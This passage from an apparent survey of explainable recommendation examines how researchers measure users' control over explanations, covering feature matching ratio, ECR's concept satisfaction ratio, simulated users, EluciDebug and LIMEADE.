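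A generator trained only to score well on matching can produce absurd text. Zhao and colleagues rewarded one for writing sentences that had high mutual information, or a strong statistical association, with the requested feature. With no other reward, it reached an FMR of 90 per cent on Yelp and produced text such as "Sauce sauce good and sauce sauce great sauce sauce". The researchers then added rewards for staying close to the original generator and for variety. FMR fell to 85 per cent, and the example became "The sauce was a little too sweet but the flavor was great."

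A generator can also have a high FMR and still write bland sentences. In the same experiments, PEPLER-D, which opened its prompt with the feature, had the highest FMR on Yelp, at 88 per cent, but many of its sentences were like "The food is good." Zhao and colleagues asked 25 people to rate explanations from four systems for relevance to the assigned feature, informativeness and satisfaction. PEPLER-D came second for relevance but last for informativeness and satisfaction. The generator with the lowest FMR, at 34 per cent, came last for relevance. FMR therefore seems to reflect whether people think an explanation stays on topic, but it is a poor guide to whether they like it.

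Zhao and colleagues measured sentiment separately, using a classifier to check whether an explanation's tone matched the predicted rating. On TripAdvisor, PETER's explanations matched the five-point rating in 51 per cent of cases, and extra training raised this to 71 per cent. They also asked participants to guess, from the explanations alone, which of two items was better. With their best system, participants agreed with the model 68 per cent of the time when the predicted ratings differed by one star, and about 93 per cent when they differed by three or four.

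These are useful tests of the setting that had failed in NETE's case study. However, Zhao and colleagues tested one group of generators for features and applied these tests to another, and NETE was only in the feature group. Their main experiments do not show how often a generator produces a sentence with both the requested topic and the requested tone.

### How the measure drifted away from control

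Researchers who wanted a more specific measure than word overlap soon adopted FMR. *Hierarchical Aspect-guided Explanation Generation for Explainable Recommendation* (2021) uses it because BLEU and ROUGE cannot show whether a sentence covers the target topic. Sani and colleagues' table of the metrics used to evaluate 20 explainable recommenders lists FMR for eight of them, including NETE.

The definition of FMR later changed, though. Li and colleagues had defined it by the feature given to the generator, and pointed out that they could therefore apply it only to their own method. *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation* defines it by the feature in the reference sentence, as do *Personalized Prompt Learning for Explainable Recommendation* (2022) and *Disentangling Likes and Dislikes in Personalized Generative Explainable Recommendation* (2024). The two definitions give identical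 results when the generator receives the reference feature. When it receives no feature, the newer FMR measures how well the generator guesses what a reviewer chose to write about.

In one test case, a guest had written about spacious rooms and a large tub, and PETER generated a sentence about the pool and the gym. This counts as a miss, although the guest hadn't requested a topic and may have liked the pool. PETER's score of 0.07 on TripAdvisor is a useful baseline for PETER+, but it doesn't show a low level of control, because PETER has no feature input through which a user could choose a topic.

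By 2026, FMR had almost lost its original purpose. *Beyond Factual Correctness* reports FMR for seven recommenders in a test without user requests, and classes it as a diversity metric. PURE, which performs best on most measures, has an FMR of 0.168 for books, 0.135 for films and television and 0.155 for Yelp. These figures measure something different from NETE's 0.80, so the lower values don't show a loss of control.

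The same paper introduces two error rates to cover what FMR misses. One is the share of features in an explanation that the item does not have, and the other is the share that the user's past preferences do not support. On Yelp, PURE and G-Refer had similar FMRs, at 0.155 and 0.147, but the preference error rate was 12 per cent for PURE and 55 per cent for G-Refer. The new measures improve the evaluation of explanations that nobody has asked to change, but the preference measure could penalise a system for following a user's request. If a traveller with no recorded interest in pools asks about the pool, a sentence that answers her may count as an error.

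*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* proposes another replacement for FMR, which it criticises for relying on exact matching and ignoring sentiment. It proposes using a language model to break reviews into short statements, each with a topic and a sentiment, and then checking how many of an explanation's statements the user's review supports. Across six generators and five product categories, average support ranged from 4 to 33 per cent, while a standard measure of similarity in meaning gave scores of 0.81 to 0.90. Support was low partly because the test counts a true statement as unsupported if it concerns something the reviewer left out.

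Sani and colleagues also use a language model, which can match a remark about hot and cold dishes to the variety of food. Eighteen annotators rated samples of its matching 4.5 out of 5 on average. A similar method would give our hotel site credit for answering a question about location with the distance to the station. But Sani and colleagues compare explanations with reviews, and their system does not take requests. To measure control, an evaluator would have to compare the explanation with the user's request instead, which looks like a small change.

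*UCEpic* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2022) instead begins with the required phrases and builds the sentence around them. The program predicts how many words to insert in each gap, fills them in, and repeats until it has nothing to add. It never removes the starting phrases, so an FMR based on them would be 1 by design, which makes the ratio redundant. The researchers suggest that users could change the phrases to alter an explanation. If a shopper entered "Dolby Atmos", the explanation would mention it even if the television didn't have it.

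Some recent work again scores explanations by word overlap alone. Hasan and Ding (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Aspect Representation towards Explainable Recommendation*, use the same three review collections as NETE and evaluate their explanations only with BLEU and ROUGE. Their generator uses predefined topics such as service and cleanliness, but users do not choose among them, so the original FMR would not apply.

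Explainers based on large language models accept much broader requests than a single feature, and it is harder to check whether they have followed them. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which researchers varied the information, intended reader and purpose given in the prompt, then read a subset of the explanations to see whether the model had followed each instruction. The model generally did so, and its explanations for lay users avoided jargon. However, whenever the prompt also included information about how the recommender had reached its suggestion, the model systematically ignored the user's viewing history. Searching the explanations for one requested word would not have revealed this, because they still named films and gave reasons.

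## A conversational recommender: counting how often feedback is obeyed

NETE handles each request separately. *Towards Explainable Conversational Recommendation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents ECR, a system that revises its recommendation and explanation over several rounds as the user comments on the reasons it gives. The paper is one of two in which Nauta and colleagues found a measurement of control. It reports how much the explanations improved after feedback, which Nauta and colleagues call Human Feedback Impact, and how often an explanation did what the user had asked.

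### Reacting to a reason

Chen and colleagues give the example of a film fan. ECR suggests *Pulp Fiction* and describes it as a dark comedy with a great cast. He doesn't want a comedy, so ECR offers *Ice Age*, an anime with a lot of action. He dislikes anime but likes the idea of action, and the third suggestion, *Mission Impossible*, suits him. Other conversational recommenders asked direct questions, such as which category of film the user likes. The researchers think that reacting to a reason is easier than answering such questions for someone who is only browsing.

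ECR works with concepts, which are words for features, such as "documentary" or "comedy". It recognises 791 of them for films and television, 652 for electronics and 1,004 for restaurants. To assess a film for a user, it compares the concepts in the user's reviews with those in reviews of the film, calculates how important each one is for that user and film, and selects a few. These help determine the film's predicted score, and ECR recommends the film with the highest score. It then writes a sentence using those concepts. The user replies with concepts she likes, concepts she dislikes, or both, and her reply also counts as a rejection of the film. ECR updates its calculations and tries again until she accepts a film or the conversation reaches its limit (five rounds in the experiments).

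ECR has a better claim to faithfulness than NETE because the concept it selects for the sentence is also an input to the score, whereas NETE's rating predictor never receives a feature. But ECR's score also depends on learned profiles of the user and the item, which don't correspond to any concept a sentence could name, and nobody measured how much the named concept affected the score.

ECR can process only some kinds of feedback. It could not handle a request for a film now showing at a local cinema, for example, because it has no data on where the user lives or what is showing there. Chen and colleagues argue that a system should show users which kinds of feedback it can process, but real requests may still not fit the format. In their diagram of the system, a user turns down a documentary and asks, "Anything more fun?" ECR can record "documentary" as a disliked concept, but it can use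 the request for something fun only if "fun" is on its list of concepts.

In the notation used earlier, e(f(x), u), the user's feedback u changes the model f and the item x as well as the explanation. When "comedy" disappears from the next explanation, ECR may have recommended a film that isn't a comedy, or it may have recommended another comedy without mentioning the genre.

### Two updates from one comment

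ECR uses each comment in two ways, which Chen and colleagues call the global and local views.

The global update changes the model's parameters. For a given user and item, each concept in the user's reviews has an importance a between 0 and 1, and the importances add up to 1. After feedback, ECR retrains to make the following quantity as low as possible:

L = Σ log(1 − a⁺) + Σ log(a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the importance of a concept the user likes and a⁻ the importance of one she dislikes. The full version repeats both terms for the concepts in the item's reviews. If "comedy" has an importance of 0.30 and she rejects it, its term is log 0.30, or about −1.2. Reducing the importance to 0.05 would lower the term to about −3.0, so retraining pushes the importance down. A separate term pushes the rejected film's score below those of items she is known to like, and a penalty keeps the new parameters close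 to the old ones.

All users and items share these parameters, so one person's comment can correct a general fault in the model. But it may do little for that person, because a handful of comments can hardly shift parameters trained on hundreds of thousands of reviews. The researchers say that this method usually fails to remove a disliked concept from the explanation.

The local update works directly on the concepts. ECR represents each one as a list of numbers, which places it at a point in a space where related concepts should lie close together. It averages the liked concepts into one point, ĉ⁺, and the disliked concepts into another, ĉ⁻. Then it gives every concept c a preference score according to which point is nearer:

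β = (‖c − ĉ⁻‖ − ‖c − ĉ⁺‖) / ‖ĉ⁺ − ĉ⁻‖

The double bars mean distance. Suppose the liked and disliked points are 4 units apart, and "thriller" lies 1 unit from the liked point and 3 from the disliked one. Its score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Scores range from −1 at the disliked point to 1 at the liked point. Asking for action therefore also raises the score of "thriller" if the two concepts are close together.

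The paper prints this formula, its equation 4, with the two distances in the numerator swapped, which would give "thriller" −0.5. The paper's text describes the version above, with the maximum at the liked point. The printed sign is almost certainly a misprint, because a program that used it would favour whatever the user had just rejected and could not have produced the paper's results.

In each round, ECR gives the latest feedback a weight of 0.8 and all earlier feedback a combined weight of 0.2. If the user comments in every round, the weight of her first comment falls from 0.8 to 0.16 and then to 0.032. This makes sense for someone who isn't in the mood for a comedy, but less for someone who never wants to see a horror film and assumes that saying so once is enough.

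ECR then combines the two sets of importances. The local set starts with a weight of 0.9, which the program adjusts as it learns, so what the user has just said initially outweighs what the model learned from reviews.

The recommendation also gets a local score, but a cruder one. An item scores 0 if the user has just rejected it or if its reviews mention none of her liked concepts, and 1 otherwise. Disliked concepts are not part of this rule and affect the choice of film only indirectly, through the concepts ECR selects and the retrained parameters. ECR is therefore better equipped to avoid mentioning documentaries than to avoid recommending them.

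### A word the sentence must contain

Unlike NETE, ECR forces the first concept it selects from the item's reviews into every explanation. One network starts from that word and writes backwards to the beginning of the sentence, and another then continues from the word to the end. For "documentary", the first network might produce "It is a very good" in reverse order, and the second might add "about the battle of Thermopylae". The other selected concepts are optional, although training penalises the program for leaving them out.

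UCEpic receives its required phrases in advance, but ECR selects its own required word, with some deliberate randomness. A concept the user likes is certain to appear only if ECR selects it, so it was worth counting how often users got what they asked for.

ECR only selects concepts that appear in the item's reviews, which guarantees that a reviewer mentioned the concept but not that the generated sentence is true. A review that mentions a hotel's lack of a pool contains the word "pool", and a review of a laptop with a terrible battery could supply the word "battery" for a sentence praising the battery. Chen and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they maintain that the forced word cannot introduce a false claim about the item.

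### The satisfaction ratio

The count is the Concept-level feedback Satisfaction Ratio (CSR). A liked concept is satisfied if it appears in the new explanation, and a disliked concept is satisfied if it has gone. As a formula:

CSR = (liked concepts present + disliked concepts absent) / all concepts in the feedback

Suppose our traveller gives the hotel site two rounds of feedback:

| Feedback | Next explanation | Score |
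|---|---|---|
| Dislikes "pool" | It is a quiet hotel with a rooftop pool. | 0 |
| Likes "quiet" | (the same sentence) | 1 |
| Dislikes "pool" | Guests praise the breakfast. | 1 |
| Likes "breakfast" | (the same sentence) | 1 |

The CSR is 3/4, or 0.75. But the second explanation no longer includes "quiet", which she asked for only one round earlier. If an evaluator instead compared the final sentence with everything she had said, it would satisfy two of her three distinct preferences, for a ratio of 0.67. The paper's definition doesn't specify which calculation to use. The difference could matter over five rounds, particularly in a system that gives old comments so little weight.

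For liked concepts, CSR is nearly the same as the feature matching ratio that Li and colleagues used for NETE, and it has the same limitations. The test for disliked concepts is new. It checks whether a user can get a reason removed, which is what our traveller wanted when she asked for an explanation without the gym.

Removing a word is easy, though, and an explanation like "This is a nice place" satisfies every dislike on the list. Chen and colleagues wanted feedback to do more than this. In their example, a user who says she dislikes documentaries should stop getting them as recommendations. But CSR is calculated only from the words of the explanation, so if ECR recommended another documentary and praised its photography, the dislike would count as satisfied.

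### Users made from reviews

The main experiments used only simulated users. The researchers built them from Amazon reviews of electronics, Amazon reviews of films and television, and Yelp reviews of restaurants, and set aside a tenth of each collection for testing. For each test review, the reviewed item was the target and the review's first sentence was the reference explanation. ECR ranked candidate items from a pool of 256. If it did not rank the target first, the simulated user gave feedback.

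Suppose a test review begins "A gripping thriller with a clever ending", and ECR describes its first suggestion as a good mystery. "Mystery" is probably among the 20 concepts closest in meaning to "thriller", so the simulated user replies that it likes thrillers. If ECR had mentioned only a cartoon, the simulated user would not have brought up thrillers but would have objected to the cartoon, because it objects to any "unimportant" concept in the explanation. "Unimportant" presumably means absent from the reference.

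Most earlier work gave the system concepts from the reference. Requiring a related concept to trigger each one is an improvement, because people often realise what they want when they see something close to it.

The researchers adapted two older explainable recommenders, NRT and CAML, for comparison. Both learned from rejected items, but only CAML learned from comments about concepts. The table gives the results after five rounds for electronics, films and restaurants, in that order. The hit ratio is the share of cases in which the target came first. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure word overlap with the reference sentence.

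| System | CSR | Hit ratio | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | 0.08 / 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.176 / 0.194 / 0.204 | 1.04 / 1.49 / 1.26 | 13.16 / 14.43 / 11.36 |
| CAML | 0.12 / 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.202 / 0.272 / 0.234 | 1.12 / 1.47 / 1.15 | 14.74 / 14.56 / 12.00 |
| ECR, global update only | 0.38 / 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.272 / 0.274 / 0.258 | 1.49 / 1.53 / 1.52 | 15.73 / 15.78 / 13.37 |
| ECR | 0.94 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.448 / 0.386 / 0.432 | 2.10 / 2.31 / 2.17 | 19.88 / 18.92 / 19.34 |

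NRT's CSR supplies the baseline missing from the October paper on NETE. NRT never receives comments about concepts, so its score of 8 to 20 per cent is roughly how often a system satisfies them by accident. CAML does receive them and scores about the same, so accepting feedback gave its users almost no control over the explanation.

Both scores are surprisingly low. A program that changed the subject at random would drop most disliked concepts, so the older systems presumably kept repeating what users had rejected.

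ECR's result is far above this baseline on all three datasets. With only the global update, ECR satisfied fewer than half of the comments, which fits the researchers' argument that this update is weak. The local update accounts for most of the rest. These results are much stronger evidence of control than the conversation about *Pulp Fiction*.

### Perfect obedience, worse recommendations

A high CSR does not mean that the system is good. On the electronics data, Chen and colleagues also tested ECR with only the local update, with users who gave only likes, and with users who gave only dislikes:

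| Version | CSR | Hit ratio | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global update only | 0.38 | 0.272 | 1.49 | 15.73 |
| Local update only | 1.00 | 0.230 | 1.60 | 19.51 |
| Likes only | 0.93 | 0.406 | 1.89 | 19.69 |
| Dislikes only | 0.99 | 0.272 | 1.13 | 14.37 |
| Full system | 0.94 | 0.448 | 2.10 | 19.88 |

The local-only version satisfied every comment, but it found the target barely half as often as the full system, and its BLEU score was about a quarter lower. The researchers explain that it follows the feedback and ignores the user's other interests. Someone using CSR to choose among the five versions would have picked the one that was worst at recommending.

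The damage to the text is less clear, because the local-only version's ROUGE-L score is almost as high as the full system's. The version with only dislikes is a better example of a system that follows feedback but produces poor text. It satisfied 99 per cent of comments but had the lowest BLEU and ROUGE-L scores, which would make sense if most of its success came from leaving words out.

The global-only version had by far the lowest CSR and did poorly on every other measure, so following feedback seems to help a great deal, up to a point. The full system has a CSR a few points below the highest but makes better recommendations, because it weighs what the user has said against what it had already learned about her. That is probably a good tradeoff for a shop. A traveller who has twice asked not to hear about the pool might disagree, and CSR rightly counts the times her request was ignored.

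### The answer inside the feedback

The simulated user's likes come from the same review sentence that BLEU and ROUGE-L use as the reference, so each like gives ECR a word from the text its output is scored against.

The runs with one kind of feedback indicate how much this matters. When users gave only likes, ECR scored 1.89 on BLEU and 19.69 on ROUGE-L, close to the full system's 2.10 and 19.88. Without likes, its scores fell to 1.13 and 14.37, about the same as CAML's 1.12 and 14.74 with both kinds of feedback. ECR's advantage over CAML in explanation quality therefore disappeared when its users stopped supplying words from the reference.

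CAML was also given those words but made little use of them, so ECR was clearly better at putting them into a sentence. CSR already measures this ability, and the higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores mostly reflect it again, so they are weak evidence that feedback improved the rest of the explanation. Chen and colleagues observe that explanation quality may stop rising once ECR has found the reference concept. NETE had a similar advantage when Li and colleagues gave it a feature from the reviewer's own sentence.

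The leak also affects the recommendations. A liked concept comes from a review of the target, and ECR lowers the local score of every item whose reviews don't mention that concept. The hit ratio was 0.406 with likes alone and 0.272 with dislikes alone.

The researchers point out that the version with only dislikes still improved on its own starting point, although it was never given a reference concept. This is better evidence that feedback works, but it doesn't avoid the problem completely, because a user who objects to exactly the concepts the reference lacks still reveals information about the reference, though more slowly.

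CSR doesn't depend on the reference in this way, since it compares the explanation with the comment. But the simulated comments make the task easier for ECR, because every liked concept is something a reviewer associated with the target and is close in meaning to a word ECR has just used. The results don't show what happens when a user asks for something that no available item offers, or changes the subject.

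Two additions would have made the quality scores easier to interpret. The researchers could have taken the feedback from one sentence of a review and scored the explanation against another. They could also have tested a fixed template, such as "This is a good" followed by the liked concept, to see how much overlap the supplied word produces on its own.

Simulated users with a hidden target remain common. In *Research on Conversational Recommender System Considering Consumer Types* (2025), the simulated user's preferences are the attributes of a target item. She opens the conversation with one of those attributes, confirms an attribute only if the target has it, and accepts a list of recommendations only if the target is on it. *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2024) criticises such simulators for turning a conversation about preferences into a guessing game. It proposes a simulated user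 with no target, who discovers what she likes as the conversation goes on. This user is closer to the browsing customer that Chen and colleagues had in mind, and she would have no reference sentence to leak.

### What the three assessors judged

Chen and colleagues also hired three experienced assessors to judge explanations for 100 test cases from the electronics data. For each case, the assessors saw the explanations that NRT, CAML and ECR had produced after five rounds, in random order. They labelled each one as fluent or not and useful or not, and ECR came first on both.

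Agreement among the three assessors was limited. It was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.423 for fluency and 0.303 for usefulness, which the researchers call moderate and fair. The low figure for usefulness is not very surprising, since the assessors had to imagine what would be useful to a stranger shopping for a product that they themselves might not want.

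Neither label measures control, because an explanation can be fluent and useful and still mention the one thing the user asked it to leave out. The researchers could have tested control on the same 100 cases by showing the assessors the user's comments and asking whether the explanation respected them. An assessor could also have noticed when an explanation clearly described a documentary without using the word "documentary", which CSR cannot detect.

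### Whether simulated users behave like people

Chen's simulated user has firm preferences, never misreads an explanation, and objects to every irrelevant concept through five rounds. Real customers are unlikely to be so helpful, so ECR may perform worse with them than it did in this test.

Researchers could already run this kind of check in 2020, when *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* compared three film recommenders using real and simulated users. More recent simulators usually replace fixed rules with a large language model that imitates a user, and several research groups have tested how realistic the imitation is.

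Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, tested whether simulated users would rank nine film recommenders in the same order as real users. The real users had reported their satisfaction after 467 conversations. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.143 for a simulator that followed an agenda and 0.366 for one that relied mainly on a language model, so neither would be a safe basis for choosing the best system. They also found almost no agreement (0.07) between users' satisfaction and the systems' published scores for recommending the target first. ECR's hit ratio is a similar measure, so it may be a poor guide to whether anyone would enjoy using ECR.

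Simulated customers also tend to be too agreeable. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that they accept most film recommendations, while real users reject nearly half. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The AI agent serving them succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators, which volunteered more information and complained less. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that switching simulators changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

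Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, collected 4,146 conversations between people and a clothes-shopping assistant. They planned to route about a fifth of these to a deliberately bad version of the assistant. They then trained a classifier to tell human customers from simulated ones. On average, it gave the simulated conversations a 0.4 per cent probability of being human. Yet simulators trained on conversations with the good assistant showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations when paired with the bad one, as people had done. A simulator that is easy to spot can therefore still react in roughly the right direction, which is probably more important for testing a feedback system.

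*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes closest to ECR's situation. It took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs, and compared the user's actual reply with a simulated one. Real users pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements, while one GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases. The simulator's objections also depended much more than real users' did on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it objected 21 per cent of the time when another model judged the assistant's position correct and 49 per cent when that model judged it incorrect, while real users' rates were 19 and 24 per cent. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude simulators responded to disagreement more like real users.

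This distinction matters for explanations. Our traveller objects to the gym because she never exercises, even if the gym is excellent. A simulator that mainly flags errors would rarely produce her complaint, so a system could do well in the test without having to follow a preference unrelated to accuracy.

None of these studies had simulated users change an explanation, so they don't show how far ECR's 94 to 97 per cent would fall with real customers. The figure might not fall much if customers chose from the list of concepts, because the forced-word rule works the same way whoever makes the request. It would probably fall further if they asked for "anything more fun", or asked for action in one round and something calmer in the next.

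As an affordable check, Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers compare systems broadly with simulators, then report whether the conclusions hold when people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For ECR, that would mean letting a modest number of customers comment in their own words and asking each whether the next explanation did what they wanted.

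## Correcting a model through its explanations

The other paper in which Nauta and colleagues found a measurement of control is *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*. In it, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to describe short video clips in a sentence, and let people correct it when it overlooked something, such as a polar bear. The correction changes the network as well as the sentence. This gives users more control than a menu of topics does, but it is harder to evaluate. Researchers usually check whether the model has become more accurate, but accuracy can rise or fall whether or not the model did what the user asked.

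### Supplying a missing topic

The neurons of a captioning network do not normally stand for anything a person could name. To change this, Dong and colleagues started from the captions that people had written for the training videos. They ran a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, and obtained 100 topics. One contained "dog", "tail" and "barking", and another "eating" and "food". They then trained the network to write good captions and also to develop internal features that reveal which topics a video contains:

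L = −log p(caption | video) + λ × ‖predicted topics − actual topics‖²

They set λ, the weight of the topic error, to 0.1. After training, they found the neuron that contributed most to predicting each topic in each video by calculating how far the prediction fell with each neuron switched off. This gave them a dictionary mapping topics to neurons.

To make a correction, a user names a topic that the caption missed. The program looks up the neurons for that topic and adds the average activation they reach in training videos about it. The part of the network that writes the sentence is then likely to mention the topic. Finally, the program retrains the encoder, the part that processes the video, to produce the raised activations by itself:

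L = ‖v′ − v*‖² + μ × ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Here v* denotes the corrected features, v′ the retrained encoder's features, and θ and θ′ the encoder's parameters before and after retraining. The second term keeps the new encoder close to the old one, so that correcting the model on polar bears does not worsen its captions for other subjects.

The researchers tested whether a correction carries over to new videos. Their 670 test clips were so varied that they could hardly find two with the same error, so they took 20 clips with inaccurate captions and cut each in half. They corrected the network on the first half and tested it on the second. For 17 of the 20 clips, the second half's caption improved and included the previously missing topic.

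They write in their conclusion that "Several examples prove the effectiveness" of the procedure, which undersells the result. They report a success rate of 17 out of 20, which counts the three failures, whereas a demonstration would have consisted of the four successful clips in their illustration. But the test was easy, because the second half of a clip usually shows the same animal in the same place as the first. The result is therefore weak support for their claim that similar errors "will never occur in future unseen data". They do not report who supplied the topics or who judged the captions. They also did not retrain the network on the first halves with an irrelevant topic, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the user's choice of word.

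Nauta and colleagues describe the measurement as the accuracy of textual explanations after feedback. But a caption is the network's output, f(x), and the explanation is the link between neurons and topics, so the 17 improved captions show control over the model. Control over the explanation would mean that the polar bear neuron now responds to the second half of the clip. It probably does, because the retraining was designed to make it do so, but Dong and colleagues did not report the activations. A user could also make the correction without an explanation, by looking at the clip, reading the caption and supplying the missing word. If captions do not count as explanations, only one of the 361 papers, by Chen and colleagues, measured control over explanations.

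Dong and colleagues also report Human Feedback Impact, which compares the model's scores before and after the corrections. Across the whole test set, BLEU rose from 0.446 to 0.449 after the 20 corrections, and METEOR, another score for similarity to human captions, rose from 0.297 to 0.298. They sensibly treat these figures as a sign that the corrections did no harm elsewhere. The gains are too small to show anything more, and the test set includes the 20 corrected clips.

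### Dragging a word's bar

In the email sorter that Sokol and Flach describe, users make their corrections on the explanation itself. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, call this explanatory debugging. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorts messages into two folders with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. It estimates the probability of a word n in a folder c as

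Pr(n | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in messages already in the folder, p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, and the sums run over all the words. A bar chart displays these probabilities. If a user drags the hockey bar for "goalie" upwards, the program increases p, which has the same effect as adding occurrences of the word to the hockey messages. Users can also add words, delete them and undo any change. As a folder fills up, F grows and would gradually outweigh the user's adjustment, so the program rescales p to keep the two in proportion.

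The bar shows a quantity that the classifier actually uses, so moving it changes both the explanation e and the model f. Unless the software is faulty, an experiment is needed only to find out whether people can use the bars to get the sorter they want.

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them messages about hockey and baseball. The classifier started with five examples of each and had another 1,185 messages left to classify. Forty participants used the full EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, in which they could only label messages as further examples. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. F1, the accuracy score in the table, ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and misfiled messages.

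| Average result | Full EluciDebug | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the classifier they used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 gain per action with that classifier | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| F1 when recalculated with every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The group with explanations finished with better classifiers, scoring 0.85 against the labelling group's 0.77, but the labelling group came out ahead when the researchers recalculated the results using every word from the labelled messages. The software had restricted the labelling group's classifier to ten automatically chosen words, while people in the other group had added 34.5 words on average. The original gap therefore partly reflects a limit that the labelling group could not change.

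Gain per action indicates control better, since it measures how much a person gets for her effort. Even with every word included, the full version gained more per action, at 0.97 per cent against 0.65. The labelling group did better in the recalculated comparison by labelling almost four times as many messages.

Accuracy can serve as a proxy for control in this study only because the researchers gave everyone the same goal. Their opening example is an engineer who wants her colleague Bob's messages sorted into the sports folder if they mention hockey, the project folder if they concern current work, and otherwise a folder of his own. A sorter that followed her rules perfectly might score badly against somebody else's labels. To measure her control, an evaluator would have to ask for her rules and then count how many messages went where she wanted.

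The study also cannot separate the effects of the explanations and the word controls, because one version had both, the other had neither, and no group could read the explanations without being able to edit them. The explanations do seem to have helped people understand the classifier, and people who understood it better tended to produce better classifiers, although the correlation was modest (0.28). Most participants missed the influence of folder size. Even the group whose explanations included a chart of it averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it, and users are unlikely to correct a part of the reasoning that they have not noticed.

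### Advice for a model nobody can read

Many recommenders represent a hotel or an article as a list of unnamed numbers, so they can't give users a bar to drag for each feature. *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to pass a user's advice to such a model. A second, simpler model imitates the opaque one and supplies an explanation in ordinary words. Suppose a user reads that the site recommended an article because of the word "agents", and asks for more such articles. LIMEADE finds or creates training examples that contain the word, labels them as liked, and retrains the opaque model on them. It can give more weight to examples that resemble the article on the screen, since a word may mean something else in another field.

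In this system, the explanation can differ from what the model does. The user reacts to the imitation, but her advice reaches the original model only through new examples, and the imitation must then be updated to match. Her advice is not guaranteed to give "agents" more weight in either model.

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on 20 image classifiers, each recognising one kind of object, such as giraffes or skateboards. Every classifier started with one positive and one negative image. The researchers then added another pair of images, either with ordinary labels or with advice about which regions mattered. A program simulated the advice from the dataset's object outlines. Average accuracy started at 66.8 per cent and rose by 9.3 points with advice and 8.2 points with labels alone. Advice did better than labels alone for 16 of the 20 objects, but the difference was significant for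 only seven, and labels did significantly better for scissors. When the classifiers started with ten examples, advice brought no significant improvement.

Even the small advantage may not be due entirely to the advice. LIMEADE used each marked region to find similar material in a pool of unlabelled images and also trained on that material, while the comparison method added only the two labelled images. A fairer comparison would have retrieved neighbours of the whole, unmarked images, to isolate the value of pointing at the giraffe.

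The second test used Semantic Sanity, a public website that recommends computer science papers. It shows four terms under each recommendation, with buttons for requesting more or less of each. Twenty-one people who read such papers built a feed on a subject of their choice, once with these terms and once with a version that let them rate only whole papers. They had up to ten minutes for each, and then rated the top 20 recommendations from both feeds without knowing which feed had produced them. All 21 said the terms gave them more control, but the feeds they built with the terms were no better. The small differences favoured the version with only whole-paper ratings and were not significant.

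The advice may have barely affected the recommender, or the recommender may have followed it without improving people's feeds. Participants' comments suggest the latter. Four thought the topic ratings were too powerful, and one reported that after a few minutes nearly all the terms displayed were ones they had already liked. The researchers could have settled the question with a compliance rate, by counting the recommended papers on each topic before and after a participant marked it. They measured only the quality of the feed, so the study does not establish how much control participants had over the model.

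They did find a benefit in the records of 30 feeds built by ordinary visitors. For a recommender trained on two rated papers, adding the visitor's term ratings raised a ranking score from 0.884 to 0.899, where 1 is a perfect ranking. With five rated papers and no terms, the score was 0.901, so the term ratings, which averaged 4.4 per feed, helped about as much as three more rated papers. With ten rated papers, the gain from term ratings shrank to 0.005. Term ratings therefore seem most useful to new visitors, which matches the result for the image classifiers.

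The complaint about repeated terms also exposed a conflict between control and faithfulness. If a user asks for more papers on "fairness", such papers rise to the top, and "fairness" becomes the main reason for recommending them. The most faithful explanations then keep repeating a term the user has already given an opinion on. Lee and colleagues therefore had the site choose terms partly at random, favoring influential ones. In the records of 300 users' feeds, this kept the number of different terms fairly steady as users gave more advice, whereas showing only the most influential terms would have reduced it. Users have more terms to react to, but an explanation may now omit a more important reason. An evaluation that counted only opportunities for control would miss this drawback.

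### Disabling a prototype

Part-prototype image classifiers resemble EluciDebug in that the explanation is part of the model. Such a classifier learns a collection of typical parts, such as a red beak, and looks for them in each new photograph. In the common design, its score for a species is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wⱼ × sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the similarity between prototype j and the best-matching patch of the photograph, and wⱼ is the prototype's weight. The explanation consists of each prototype's picture, similarity and weight.

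In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) call part-prototype models "in principle static". Training fixes the same prototypes for all users, who can at most choose how many to view. Nauta and Seifert propose letting users disable prototypes they object to, and measuring the Human Feedback Impact on both the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations.

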